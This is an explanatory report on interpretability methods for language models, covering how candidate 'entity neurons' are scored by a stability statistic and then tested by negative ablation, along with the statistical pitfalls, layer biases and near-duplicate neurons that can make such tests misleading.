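# Trust filters for localised neurons: using negative ablation to decide which candidates count as genuine

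## Why candidate neurons need a second test

In interpretability research, a trust filter is a rule for deciding whether a neuron in a language model really contributes to the behaviour that a ranking has linked it to. Researchers choose a narrow behaviour, such as recalling facts about one person, score every neuron in the model and take the highest scorers as candidates. They then suppress each candidate while the model runs and check what the model can no longer do. The filter keeps a candidate if the chosen behaviour gets worse, other behaviours stay intact and the model still produces sensible text.

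A ranking alone cannot show that a neuron is genuine, because some neuron always comes first. Alibaba's open model Qwen2.5-7B has more than half a million neurons of the relevant kind, and one of them will rank first for Barack Obama even if none has anything to do with him. In *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026) ranked this model's neurons for each of 200 well-known people, places and other subjects, then put the top neuron for each through a filter, which 131 of the 200 passed. How much we can conclude from a pass depends on what a neuron is and what it means to call one "genuine".

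### Neurons and the residual stream

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token it holds a vector, a long list of numbers, and a stack of layers updates that vector step by step. Researchers call this running state the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the step from one layer to the next as

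$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell$$

where $h_\ell$ is the state after layer $\ell$. The layer adds to what is already there. Its attention block mainly moves information between tokens. Its MLP block (short for multi-layer perceptron) works on each token separately, and researchers have often traced the retrieval of facts to it.

An MLP block consists of thousands of neurons, and each neuron amounts to a pair of fixed vectors. One of the two is a detector. The block compares it with the current state, and the match determines a single number, the neuron's activation. The other is the vector that the neuron writes: the block multiplies it by the activation and adds the result to the residual stream. With $k_i$ for the detector of neuron $i$, $v_i$ for its written vector and $f$ for a simple nonlinear function, the output for a state $x$ is, apart from a constant,

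$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = \sum_i a_i v_i, \qquad a_i = f(x \cdot k_i).$$

This picture comes from Geva, Schuster and colleagues' *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020), which calls the detectors "keys" and the written vectors "values". They sampled 160 neurons from a 16-layer model, retrieved the 25 pieces of text that activated each one most, and had graduate students look for patterns. One neuron responded to text ending in a range of times, another to text about television shows. Most current models compute a neuron's activation by multiplying the outputs of two detectors, so it can be negative as well as positive. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (Ye, Suzuki and colleagues, 2025) applies the same description to these models.

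Since a neuron contributes one term to a sum, an experimenter can change that term and leave the rest of the layer alone. Ablation means overriding a neuron's activation during a run to see what the model loses. Multiplying the activation by $\alpha$ changes the residual stream at that point by $(\alpha - 1)\,a_i v_i$. A multiplier of 1 changes nothing, and a multiplier of 0 silences the neuron. Negative ablation uses a multiplier below zero, so the neuron writes in the opposite direction to usual. Researchers also ablate by substituting the neuron's average activation, or its activation on some other text. The choice matters because, as *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) warns, setting a component to zero can cause disruptions that never occur when the model runs normally. That paper also calls ablation "knockout".

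### One neuron, several jobs

A single neuron can do more than one thing. In Geva and colleagues' sample, annotators found 3.6 patterns per neuron on average. Some of these patterns were related, but researchers also regularly find neurons that respond to apparently unrelated things.

The usual explanation for why one neuron serves unrelated features is superposition, in which a network represents more features of its input than it has neurons. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated this in very small networks. One network had to represent five features in two dimensions. It kept only the two most important when the features were usually present together, but kept all five, arranged like the corners of a pentagon, when each was rare. This arrangement causes interference because each feature looks slightly like its neighbours, but the network can tolerate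 it because rare features seldom occur together. For large language models, as Barez and colleagues point out, superposition is still a hypothesis, and a neuron can come to serve unrelated features for other reasons.

Opinion has shifted back and forth on whether single neurons are the right thing to study. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) calls the question unsettled. It cites one group that found neurons harder to interpret than features learned by a separate network, and another that controlled a model's subject–verb agreement with about a hundred plain neurons. Ye and colleagues found only a small advantage for learned features. These results justify testing individual neurons, but not assuming that a neuron which serves one behaviour serves no other.

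In the list of candidates that Yona and colleagues published, neuron 17460 in layer 2 ranked first for both Troy and Helen of Troy. Both names end in the same word, and the study read activations at the end of the name. The neuron passed the filter for Troy but failed it for Helen of Troy. A neuron should therefore be called "trustworthy" only with respect to a specific behaviour.

### From ranking to report

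The whole procedure has six steps. Here they are as Yona and colleagues applied them to Barack Obama:

1. Score. The researchers give the model short prompts such as "The origin of Barack Obama" and "The role of Barack Obama", and record the activation of every neuron at the last token of the name. Their score favours neurons whose activation is both strong and steady across the prompts.
2. Select. The top neuron is number 10941 in layer 2, near the bottom of a stack of 28 layers. So far it is only a candidate.
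3. Ablate. They lower the multiplier on this neuron from 1 to −3 in small steps. At each step they measure how well the model recalls facts about Obama, which is the target behaviour, and about Donald Trump, which serves as the control.
4. Keep or reject. A rule turns these measurements into a verdict. It looks for a substantial loss on the target, and for signs of collapse, a general breakdown of the model's output that would harm every behaviour at once.
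5. Test the survivors further. In a question such as "Who is the spouse of X?", the researchers give the X an average state taken from many subjects, set neuron 10941 by hand to the level it has when Obama's name is present, and see whether the model answers as if the question were about Obama. This is injection. They also misspell or rephrase the name and check whether the same neuron still comes first.
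6. Report. The published table gives a layer, a neuron number and a yes or no for each of the 200 subjects.

### Three things "genuine" can mean

Calling neuron 10941 a genuine Obama neuron could mean three things. The first is association, where the neuron's activation is high when the text is about Obama and ordinary when it is not. The ranking in step 1 already gives evidence for this. The second is necessity together with specificity, where the model needs the neuron to recall facts about Obama but not facts about anyone else. Specificity is the extent to which an ablation harms the target more than the controls. The third is sufficiency, where activating the neuron alone is enough to make the model produce facts about Obama when nothing in the text mentions him. Injection tests for sufficiency.

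None of these claims follows from another. *A Mechanistic Study of AI-Text Detection Neurons in Frozen BERT* (2026) shows that neurons can be associated with a task without being necessary for it. The study identified between 53 and 92 neurons whose activity helped to tell machine-written text from human text in BERT, an older language model. It then replaced their activations with averages and ran a small classifier on all 9,216 neurons. Because thousands of other neurons carried the same information, the classifier lost at most about a tenth of a percentage point of accuracy for five of the six text generators, hardly more than it lost when random neurons were replaced.

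Neurons can also be sufficient without being necessary. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, took questions that need two steps, such as a Lion King riddle with the answer "Scar", and replaced the activations of 12 neurons with those from a simpler question with the answer "Simba". In most cases this switched the model's preference to the simpler question's answer. Yavuz then tried every subset of the 12. In Llama-3.2-1B, for 7 of the 10 questions that the full group switched, two subsets with no neurons in common could each make the switch, so neither subset was necessary.

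Necessity and specificity should also be measured separately, even though the filter combines them. For example, a neuron that helps the model produce grammatical English is necessary for recalling facts about Obama in English, but it isn't specific to Obama. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) measured both properties for sets of neurons and found that they were quite closely correlated. That is reassuring, but the result applies to sets of neurons on particular tasks and cannot replace the comparison for an individual candidate.

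A trust filter tests specific necessity but not sufficiency, so Yona and colleagues run injection as a separate step. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book-length account of deep learning theory, treats an ablation result as evidence of necessity only under the tested conditions, since another part of the network might compensate on other inputs. Negative ablation reverses the neuron's contribution instead of removing it, so a loss under a negative multiplier is weaker evidence of necessity than the same loss when the neuron is silent.

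Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) make a similar distinction in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*. An intervention supports the claim that changing a component changes the behaviour on the prompts tested, but not the claim that the component is the mechanism behind the behaviour. Researchers often blur the two claims. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, examined ten papers and found that none had a section setting out the assumptions under which its ablations or other checks would establish the causal claim.

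### False passes and false rejections

A filter can err by keeping a neuron that does not serve the target (a false pass) or by dropping one that does (a false rejection).

Yavuz gives an example of how neurons could pass a silencing test and be wrongly credited with holding knowledge. The small model Qwen3-0.6B answered ten two-option questions about capital cities. Silencing 12 selected neurons cut the model's margin in favour of the right letter by 27 per cent, while silencing 12 random neurons did almost nothing. But when Yavuz replaced the selected neurons' activations with the values they had on other capital questions, the margin barely moved. The activations were nearly the same whatever the question. The model's answers depended on a steady signal from these neurons, but Yavuz found no sign that the signal carried information about any particular city.

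Whether a trust filter would have caught this depends on the controls. Suppose someone had proposed the 12 neurons as the place where the model stores the capital of France. If the controls were other capital questions in the same format, the filter would have rejected the neurons, because silencing them also hurt the model's performance on those questions, but with a very different kind of control they might well have passed. The comparison with random neurons, which many studies rely on, did not reveal the problem.

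False rejections have at least two sources. One is redundancy, as the BERT study shows. When many neurons carry the same information, removing a few can do too little damage for the filter to detect. Another is superposition. If a neuron contributes both to recall of Obama and to something the controls measure, ablating it harms both, and the filter rejects it as non-specific even though it contributes to the target. Rejection therefore doesn't show that a neuron is irrelevant. A stricter rule will usually reduce false passes but increase false rejections, and which error matters more depends on how the researcher plans to use the list.

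### Where the practice comes from

Negative ablation follows the reasoning of lesion studies in neuroscience, which infer what a part of the brain does from what a person or animal loses when that part is damaged. Yona and colleagues also borrow from neuroscience in calling their candidate neurons "entity cells", after the "grandmother cell", a hypothetical brain cell that responds to one familiar person.

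*Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers* (Dai, Dong and colleagues, 2021) is an influential early study of facts in language models. The researchers gave BERT fill-in-the-blank sentences such as "The capital of Ireland is ___" and scored neurons by their contribution to the right answer, which left about four neurons per fact. Setting these neurons to zero lowered the probability of the right answer by 29 per cent on average, and doubling their activations raised it by 31 per cent. Zeroing neurons chosen only for being highly active lowered the probability by just 1.5 per cent, so high activity was a poor guide to which neurons the right answer depended on.

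Dai and colleagues separated "true-positive" from "false-positive" neurons by keeping those that scored highly across many wordings of the same fact, assuming that neurons concerned with syntax or vocabulary would drop out as the wording changed. After selection, they used ablation to show that the neurons they had kept mattered, and they checked for side effects when erasing whole relations such as place of birth. A trust filter instead uses ablation during selection, and a candidate must pass this test to stay on the list. Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026) note in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* that researchers have since disputed whether interventions on knowledge neurons locate knowledge.

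The term "trust filter" comes from Yona and colleagues, who use it in two ways. In their description of the method, it means a comparison between injecting the right neuron, the wrong neuron and none, but in their discussion and appendices it means the ablation test. This report uses the second sense.

Other papers run similar tests under different names. Cavus and colleagues use "causal validation" for scaling the activations of neurons linked to false answers and comparing the effect with that of random neurons from the same layers. *FearCaut-Qwen* (2026), a study of emotion recognition in a model that handles images and text, uses the same phrase and calls its rule a "gate". A set of neurons passes only if turning it down lowers recall for the target emotion (the share of its cases that the model recognises) by at least 0.05, and if that drop exceeds both the average change in the other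 emotions and the effect of the best matched control set. *Identifying Multi-modal Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers via Two-stage Filtering* (2025) likewise judges neurons by how much target knowledge the model loses without them and how much other knowledge it retains.

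## How neurons are scored, and how scores produce false positives

A trust filter tests only the neurons that a localisation score has selected. Yona and colleagues tested one neuron for each of their 200 subjects. How reliable a pass is depends a good deal on how many of the selected neurons are genuine. Even a weak filter will return a mostly genuine list if nearly all of them are, whereas a strict filter will still let some accidents through if there are few genuine neurons to find.

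### The stability score, step by step

Write $a(x)$ for a neuron's activation on prompt $x$, read at the last token of the subject's name. Raw activations are hard to compare, because some neurons normally swing between large values while others hardly move. Yona and colleagues therefore ran the model on 399 generic prompts, such as "The Eiffel Tower is located in", and computed each neuron's mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ on them. They express every later activation as a distance from that mean:

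$$z(x) = \frac{a(x) - \mu}{\sigma + \epsilon}, \qquad \epsilon = 10^{-6}.$$

A $z$ of 3 means the neuron is three of its own standard deviations above its usual level. The tiny constant $\epsilon$ only prevents division by zero.

The model then reads $K$ prompts about one subject. With $\bar z$ for the mean of a neuron's $K$ values and $s$ for their standard deviation, the stability score is

$$S = \frac{\bar z^{\,2}}{s + \epsilon}.$$

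The candidate is the neuron with the highest $S$ in the model. Qwen2.5-7B has 28 layers of 18,944 neurons, so each candidate is the highest-scoring of 530,432 neurons.

Ignoring $\epsilon$, $S$ equals $|\bar z|$ times $|\bar z|/s$. The second factor is a signal-to-noise ratio, which is high when the response varies little relative to its size. Because of the first factor, a strong response scores higher than a weak one with the same signal-to-noise ratio. Yona and colleagues call the combination "importance-scaled stability".

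The score squares $z$, so a neuron far below its usual level scores as high as one equally far above it. Suppose a neuron's activation is normally about 2, with a standard deviation of 0.2, and drops to 0 whenever the text is about Obama. Its $z$ is then −10, and it ranks the same as a neuron with a $z$ of +10. But negative ablation multiplies the activation by a negative number, which leaves 0 unchanged, so this neuron will fail the filter whatever its role. If the raw activation is instead well below zero, the neuron writes the reverse of its usual vector, and a negative multiplier restores the usual direction.

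The baseline also has a weakness. Yona and colleagues read the generic prompts at their final token ("in" in the Eiffel Tower example), but read the subject prompts at the end of a name. A neuron that responds to any name will therefore have a high $z$ for every subject. Such neurons do not seem to have ranked first often, since 197 different neurons filled the 200 top places. But the score for Texas involves no other state, so a neuron for American states in general can look as selective as a neuron for Texas alone.

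### Two prompts and half a million chances

Dividing by $s$ is risky when there are few prompts. Suppose there are two, and neuron A has $z$-values of 10 and 12, a strong and fairly steady response. The mean is 11 and the standard deviation is 1 (dividing by the number of prompts), so $S = 121$. Neuron B has $z$-values of 0.500 and 0.501. It is barely above its ordinary level, but the standard deviation is 0.0005, so $S$ is about 500. B scores about four times as high as A because its two values happen to be nearly equal.

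A short calculation shows how common such coincidences would be. Imagine neurons that have nothing to do with the subject, with two $z$-values that are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Then $\bar z$ and half the difference, $d = (z_1 - z_2)/2$, are independent normal variables with variance ½, and $s = |d|$. The score exceeds $t$ when $|d| < \bar z^{\,2}/t$. For large $t$ that is a narrow window next to zero, where the density of $|d|$ is $2/\sqrt{\pi}$. Since $\bar z^{\,2}$ averages ½,

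$$P(S > t) \approx \frac{2}{\sqrt{\pi}} \cdot \frac{1}{2t} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{\pi}\,t} \approx \frac{0.56}{t}.$$

For $t = 121$ this is just under 0.5%. Among 530,432 neurons, about 2,470 would score higher than neuron A by chance, and the highest of those scores would be in the hundreds of thousands.

More prompts cure this quickly, because all the values would have to agree by accident. The probability falls roughly as $1/t^{K-1}$:

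| Prompts per subject | Noise neurons expected to score above 121 |
|---|---|
| 2 | about 2,470 |
| 3 | about 18 |
| 4 | about 0.15 |
| 5 | about 0.001 |

These figures are an illustration, not an estimate for Qwen2.5-7B. Real activations are not normally distributed. A neuron's two values will also be correlated, because two prompts about the same subject share most of their words, and correlation makes near-ties more common. At a correlation of 0.9, the same calculation gives about 15,000 neurons scoring above 121 instead of 2,470, though part of that correlation may come from neurons responding to the subject, which is what the score is meant to detect.

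Rounding can also affect the scores. Yona and colleagues ran the model in half precision, which keeps about three significant figures at best. Two activations can therefore round to the same value, leaving only $\epsilon$ in the denominator, and a neuron with a mean $z$ of just 0.5 would score 250,000. If many neurons tie in this way, the strongest of them scores highest, so rounding may favour strong neurons over weak ones.

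The noise calculation is irrelevant if the study used 100 prompts, but noise would be a serious problem if it used two, and the paper is unclear about which it did. Its appendix lists 100 attributes for the template "The … of Barack Obama", from "origin" to "legal status", and describes them as the full list used in the runs. The same appendix gives $K = 2$ for localisation. The discussion of limitations repeats that figure and acknowledges that it can make results for individual subjects unstable.

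Indirect evidence suggests that most of the candidates did not rank first by chance. When Yona and colleagues repeated the ranking on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a version of the model trained further to follow instructions, the top neuron stayed the same for 190 of the 200 subjects. A chance agreement in the third decimal place would be unlikely to survive a change in the model's weights. Related subjects also share top neurons: Japan and the Empire of Japan have the same one, as do Madrid and Atlético de Madrid. If the top neurons were independent random picks from half a million, such matches would almost never occur. These neurons are responding to something in the text, though it need not be the subject.

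The easiest way to guard against a false positive for any single candidate is to score it again on new prompts. In the two-prompt illustration, a noise neuron that beat 121 once has about one chance in 214 of doing so again. Rescoring is separate from correcting for the number of neurons tested, which a later section covers.

### Steady neurons that do nothing

Ratios of this kind can fail even with plenty of data. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *RACE*, compared ways of ranking neurons for a whole skill, such as writing Python code, in the small model Qwen3-4B. For every neuron and every token the model generated, they measured how far the neuron's output pointed in the same direction as the output of its whole block. One ranking used the average of these measurements, and another divided that average by the standard deviation, giving a ratio closely related to the stability score.

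Wang and colleagues then silenced the top five MLP neurons in every layer. When they ranked neurons by average, accuracy on HumanEval+, a set of programming problems, fell from 83.5 per cent to zero. When they ranked them by ratio, it rose slightly, to 86.6 per cent. They also silenced a larger set, the top 1 per cent of neurons in each layer, after excluding those that also ranked highly on ordinary Wikipedia text. Accuracy was then 2.4 per cent with the ranking by average and 84.8 per cent with the ranking by ratio.

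They attribute the failure to neurons that contribute almost nothing most of the time. The variance of these neurons' contributions is close to zero, so dividing by it puts weak fluctuations at the top of the list. A shortage of prompts cannot explain the failure, because they scored neurons on 378 programming tasks.

In a larger model, OLMo-3.1-32B, the ratio failed differently. Silencing the 1 per cent of neurons it ranked highest for mathematics cut accuracy on competition problems from 80 to 24 per cent, but also cut accuracy on a general-knowledge test from 85 to 53 per cent. Silencing the top 1 per cent ranked by average reduced mathematics accuracy about as much but left general knowledge at 81 per cent. A trust filter should reject candidates if silencing them leaves performance on the target task intact or harms performance on the control tasks.

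The stability score differs from the ratio that Wang and colleagues tested by an extra factor of $|\bar z|$, which pushes weak responses down the list. But standardising pushes nearly silent neurons up. If a neuron's activation hardly varies across the 399 generic prompts, its $\sigma$ is tiny, so a small absolute activation becomes a large $z$.

Wang and colleagues' method replaces the ratio with a cautious estimate of the average. It starts with a prior that the average is zero and that the measurements vary, updates this with the data, and ranks neurons by the value that the true average exceeds with 95 per cent probability. The prior keeps the uncertainty above zero even if all the measurements agree exactly. For the two imaginary neurons from earlier, their formula and default settings give about 1.7 for A, with its values of 10 and 12, and zero for B. They chose those settings for their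 own measurements rather than for $z$-values, so the exact numbers mean little, but A now ranks above B, as it should.

The method still needs a fair amount of data. The top 1 per cent of MLP neurons selected with ten programming tasks had a Jaccard overlap of only 0.58 with those selected using all 378, meaning that 58 per cent of the neurons in at least one selection were in both. With 100 tasks, the overlap was 0.82. These figures are for a large group of neurons, and the top-ranked neuron is presumably more likely to change.

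### Why the winners sit in early layers

In Yona and colleagues' published list of 200 top neurons, 198 are in layers 0 to 5: 16 in layer 0, 59 in layer 1, 62 in layer 2, 35 in layer 3, 18 in layer 4 and 8 in layer 5. The other two are in layers 22 and 27. They point out that the architecture doesn't force this pattern, and they take it as a sign that early layers assemble a subject's identity for later layers to use.

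A more mundane explanation is that the score is biased towards early layers. The prompts for one subject differ only in the attribute before the name. A neuron in an early layer receives a state that still mostly represents the current token, so its activation can hardly differ between "The origin of Barack Obama" and "The role of Barack Obama". That makes $s$ small and $S$ large. In later layers, the state contains more information about the surrounding words, so the activation varies with them.

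Measurements of how states change with depth fit this account. *LatentLens* (2026) compared each text token's state with its starting state and found that the similarity dropped within the first few layers, often below 0.4 by layer 4, on a scale where 1 means the same direction. *Large Language Models Are Human-Like Internally* (2025) found that early layers are less sensitive to context than late ones.

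The list of candidates also hints that early-layer candidates often respond to the last word of a name. Four pairs of names in the list end in the same word. In three of them (the pairs ending in Japan, Madrid and Troy), both names share a neuron in layer 1 or 2. The fourth pair is Mexico and New Mexico. Mexico's neuron is in layer 1, but New Mexico's is a different one in layer 4, where the model has had more layers to combine the two words. Four pairs are too few to prove anything. All 16 layer-0 candidates failed the filter, including those for *Back to the Future*, *Inside Out*, *It* and Washington, D.C.

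The scoring formula cannot fully explain why the top neurons cluster in early layers. When Yona and colleagues applied the same procedure to four models from outside the Qwen family, the top neurons were generally spread more widely and lay deeper. If the formula alone caused the clustering, the pattern should be much the same in every model, unless the models also differ in how quickly they mix context into a token. It would help to know where the top neurons for ordinary nouns lie. If those for "kettle" are also in layers 0 to 5, the Obama neuron's depth is not evidence of anything specific to people.

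A different score can produce the opposite pattern. With Wang and colleagues' method, high scores are concentrated in late layers for both code and mathematics. They conclude that scores from different layers are not comparable, so they pick a fixed number of neurons from each layer instead of ranking all the model's neurons together. Yona and colleagues do rank all the neurons together, after standardising each one separately. This removes differences in the typical size of activations, but not in how much activations depend on context.

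The choice of score can change a study's conclusion. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) looked for neurons specific to Chinese or English, ablated the top-ranked ones and measured the damage in each language. One ranking multiplied each neuron's activation by its gradient, which estimates how much a change in the neuron would change the model's error. The English result was not robust under that ranking. When neurons were ranked by activation size alone, the English effect was statistically significant in seven of nine models, while the Chinese effect failed in two Qwen models. The only finding that held under both rankings was that most models have some language-specific structure that researchers can locate.

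### Candidates with near-duplicates

A score can also go wrong if it leads researchers to select one neuron when many others would have done equally well. *H-Neurons* (2025) used a simple classifier to identify a small set of neurons whose activity signals that a model is hallucinating, or producing false statements. To examine this problem in these "hallucination neurons", Cavus and colleagues repeated a modified version of the procedure on two small Google models, Gemma 3 4B and its medical version, MedGemma.

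Cavus and colleagues collected ten answers to each question and kept only the questions that the model got right every time or wrong every time. They then trained a classifier to predict which group a question belonged to, using the contributions of all 348,160 neurons. An L1 penalty, which grows with the total absolute size of the classifier's weights, drives most of the weights to exactly zero. In Gemma, between 4 and 10 neurons kept nonzero weights, depending on the set of questions, and the researchers treated these neurons as the candidates.

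The candidates predicted errors well on two of the three question sets. The usual measure is the chance that the classifier scores a randomly chosen wrong answer above a randomly chosen right one, where guessing would give 0.5. This chance was 0.97 for biomedical questions, 0.81 for trivia and 0.63 for questions from web searches.

With an L1 penalty, the choice among neurons that carry the same information is almost arbitrary. Suppose two neurons always make identical contributions, and the classifier needs a total weight of 1 across them. The L1 penalty is 1 whether one neuron gets all the weight or the two split it equally, so small accidents in the data decide which neuron stays. An L2 penalty uses squared weights, so it is 1 if one neuron gets all the weight but only ½ if they split it equally. The classifier therefore spreads weight over the whole group. If the highest-weighted neurons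 differ between the two penalties, the candidates probably come from groups of near-duplicates.

Cavus and colleagues turned this reasoning into checks with warning levels. The results for Gemma 3 4B were poor on all three of those that concern the selection itself:

| Check | Warning level | Trivia | Biomedical | Web searches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selected neurons with a correlation above 0.7 to an unselected neuron | more than about 30% | 7 of 10 | 8 of 8 | 4 of 4 |
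| Average Jaccard overlap when the selection is repeated on resampled data | below 0.7 | 0.47 | 0.69 | 0.45 |
| Share of selected neurons that also rank at the top under L2 | below 50% | 10% | 25% | 0% |

Of the 22 selected neurons, 19 had a close match outside the selection. Cavus and colleagues describe the warning levels as rough guidelines, but 0.69 is the only result close to a warning level.

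Cavus and colleagues' fourth check was an ablation. Silencing the selected neurons lowered Gemma's accuracy on trivia from 49.6 to 47.2 per cent, and MedGemma's accuracy on biomedical questions from 48.6 to 47.7 per cent. Both drops were statistically significant, the larger one with a p-value below 0.001. But the test compares the same questions before and after, so a small, consistent shift can be significant even if the neurons matter little. The paper lists a random-neuron baseline of 0.482 beside the Gemma result. If that figure is an accuracy, silencing random neurons from the same layers lowered accuracy by 1.4 points. Doubling the selected neurons' activations also lowered accuracy slightly in both models, which looks more like a general disturbance than control over truthfulness. The researchers did not test the models' general abilities afterwards, and they acknowledge that general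 damage remains a possible explanation.

The last check compared selections from three question sets. Four neurons appeared for both trivia and biomedical questions, far more than chance would produce, but none appeared for all three sets. Yet a classifier trained on trivia scored 0.87 on biomedical questions. This suggests that many neurons carry information about errors and that each run of the procedure selects a different sample of them. However, Vaddi and Vaddi (2026), in *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, found weaker transfer across six more varied domains, including law, moral reasoning and faulty computer code. Across five models, their classifiers scored 0.78 in the domain they were trained on but only 0.56 in others.

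Near-duplicate neurons cause two problems for a trust filter. They can create redundancy that leads the filter to reject genuine neurons. If a candidate does pass, calling it *the* neuron for the behaviour may still be too strong, because a near-duplicate might have passed as well. A procedure that keeps only the top neuron will never reveal this, and the stability score doesn't measure how far the top neuron was ahead of the second.

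Correlated activations do not prove that two neurons are interchangeable, though. Correlation concerns when neurons are active, but their effect on the rest of the model also depends on the vectors they write, which may be quite different. Only intervening on each neuron separately can show whether they are interchangeable, and Cavus and colleagues did not ablate their candidates one at a time. This is a good reason to filter neurons individually and to put a candidate's closest matches through the same filter.

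### Reproducible rankings and causal validity

In *Faithfulness to Refusal*, Eswar, Seth and colleagues (2026) tested whether rankings that barely change with new data also reflect causal importance. Their units are rows of weight matrices in both attention and MLP blocks. In the MLP matrices that hold the detectors, each row corresponds to one neuron.

For each ranking method they removed the 30 per cent of rows that it placed lowest and measured the damage, then restored the model and removed the 30 per cent that it placed highest. They measured damage by perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely next tokens that would leave the model as uncertain as it is. Their *validity gap* is the difference:

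$$\text{Gap} = \text{perplexity without the top rows} - \text{perplexity without the bottom rows}.$$

If a ranking is causally valid, deleting its bottom rows should do little damage and deleting its top rows should do severe damage, so the gap between the two should be large. A random ranking should give a gap near zero. Subtracting one from the other also removes any damage that comes simply from deleting 30 per cent of a model.

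Stability was measured by ranking the rows once with 8 text samples and once with 128, then correlating the two rankings. The unmodified model, Llama-3.1-8B, has a perplexity of 10.6.

| Ranking method | Correlation between the two rankings | Perplexity without bottom 30% | Perplexity without top 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean activation | 0.994 | 139,874 | 930,749 |
| Wanda (size of weights times size of inputs) | 0.9998 | 360,083 | 976,078 |
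| Integrated gradients | 0.965 | 98 | 1.4 million |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | 0.913 | 830 | 8.3 million |
| Random | – | 762,286 | 645,432 |

Mean activation gave almost the same ranking from 8 samples as from 128, yet removing the rows it ranked as least important destroyed the model. Integrated gradients and relevance propagation, which trace the model's prediction error back through the network, were less stable but much better at finding rows the model could do without. Eswar and colleagues explain that the stable scores depend mostly on the weights or on the overall level of activation, neither of which changes much with the text. More data did not correct these stable scores. For Wanda, perplexity after removing the lowest-ranked rows rose from 197,000 with 8 samples to 360,000 with 128.

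The validity gap is a less reliable guide than this table may suggest. Mean activation has a large positive gap, about 791,000. On another model, Qwen3-8B, its gap was 311 million, more than eight times that of relevance propagation. At such perplexities the model is broken whichever rows are removed, so the difference between the top-row and bottom-row results mostly reflects how broken it is. Their ratio is more informative. On Llama, removing the top rows gave about 7 times the perplexity of removing the bottom rows for mean activation, against about 10,000 times for relevance propagation. On Qwen the figures were about 4,700 and 52,000. The case against mean activation is therefore that it wrongly ranks some rows as dispensable. The case against Wanda is simpler. On Qwen its gap was negative, meaning that removing its bottom rows did more damage than removing its top ones, even though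 its ranking was almost perfectly stable.

Neuron-finding takes its candidates from the top of a ranked list, and Eswar and colleagues' full results show that mean activation is quite good at identifying important rows there. Removing only the top 5 per cent of rows in Llama by mean activation raised perplexity to 715,000, compared with 611,000 for relevance propagation. Random removals of the same size gave 101 in one set of draws and about 5,600 in another. The most active rows are important, but to the model's language ability as a whole. Removing candidates like these would damage performance on the controls as well as the target, or make the model collapse.

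"Stable" means different things in these studies. Yona and colleagues call a neuron stable when its activation is steady across prompts about one subject. This is evidence of association if there are enough prompts to rule out luck and the neuron is not merely responding to the last word of the subject's name. Eswar and colleagues call a ranking stable when it comes out the same on new data. This shows that the score measures some fixed property of the model, but that property could be as uninteresting as the size of its weights. Neither kind of stability shows that the model needs the neuron.

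An unstable ranking can still be informative. Relevance propagation had the least stable ranking in the table, yet it identified dispensable rows far better than mean activation did. Near-duplicate neurons can also swap ranks from run to run while the group as a whole still matters. But if a different neuron ranks first each time, it would be misleading to publish one of them as the neuron for Obama, even if it passed the filter.

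## What negative ablation does to a model

When Yona and colleagues lowered the multiplier α on the Obama neuron to −3, their measure of the model's recall about Obama fell to about an eighth of its normal level, while recall about Trump barely moved. The meaning of a result like this depends on what the multiplier does to the running state and how the rest of the model responds.

### From the multiplier to the running state

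If a neuron has activation $a$ at one token and writes along the vector $w$, multiplying its activation by α changes the state by $(\alpha - 1)\,a w$. When $a = 4$, zero ablation removes $4w$ from the state. At α = −1, the neuron writes $-4w$, shifting the state by $-8w$. At α = −3, it writes $-12w$, shifting the state by $-16w$, which is four times the change from zero ablation. A multiplier below −1 therefore reverses and enlarges the neuron's contribution.

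The multiplier is the same at every token, but the change it makes is proportional to the neuron's activation there. If a neuron is active only at the end of Obama's name, the state changes almost only there. Yona and colleagues attribute the effect mainly to the positions where the neuron would normally be active. Attention then carries the altered information to later tokens, including the one where the model answers.

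The shift grows linearly as α falls, but its effect on the answer need not. One reason is that models such as Qwen2.5-7B rescale the state to a standard size before each block reads it. Suppose $w$ has length 1 and the rest of the state has length 20, at right angles to $w$. When the neuron writes $4w$, the total length is 20.4. Zeroing the neuron reduces the total to 20, so after rescaling, the rest of the state is 2 per cent larger than in the unmodified model. At α = −3 the neuron writes $-12w$, which reverses its signal and raises the total length to 23.3, so the rest of the state is about 13 per cent smaller after rescaling.

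This matters most in early layers, where nearly all the candidates are. The state typically grows from layer to layer (Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama, 2024, *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*), so a vector of a given length is a larger part of the state in layer 2 than in layer 20.

### Why a quiet control is safe

Suppose the neuron's activation is 4 at the end of "Barack Obama" and 0.1 at the end of "Donald Trump". At α = −3, the state shifts by $16w$ in the Obama prompt and by $0.4w$ in the Trump prompt. The ratio is 40 to 1 for any multiplier and any $w$. Replacing $w$ with an arbitrary vector of the same length would still leave recall about Trump safe, but it might well harm recall about Obama, because a large enough push in almost any direction disturbs a model.

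The stability score favours neurons that behave like this, because it is higher when a neuron's activation is far from its usual level. If that level is near zero, ablation will barely change the model's output on most other prompts. So the damage is specific to Obama partly because of how the researchers chose the neuron. That part of the finding would hold even if the neuron's output were irrelevant to Obama.

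The Trump prompt is still a useful control because it would reveal a neuron that responds to any name. But if the neuron is nearly inactive on the control, ablating it adds little information beyond the activations themselves. A control prompt is more informative if the neuron is active on it, or if the experimenter shifts the model's state by as much on the control as on the target. A later section discusses the comparison with equal shifts.

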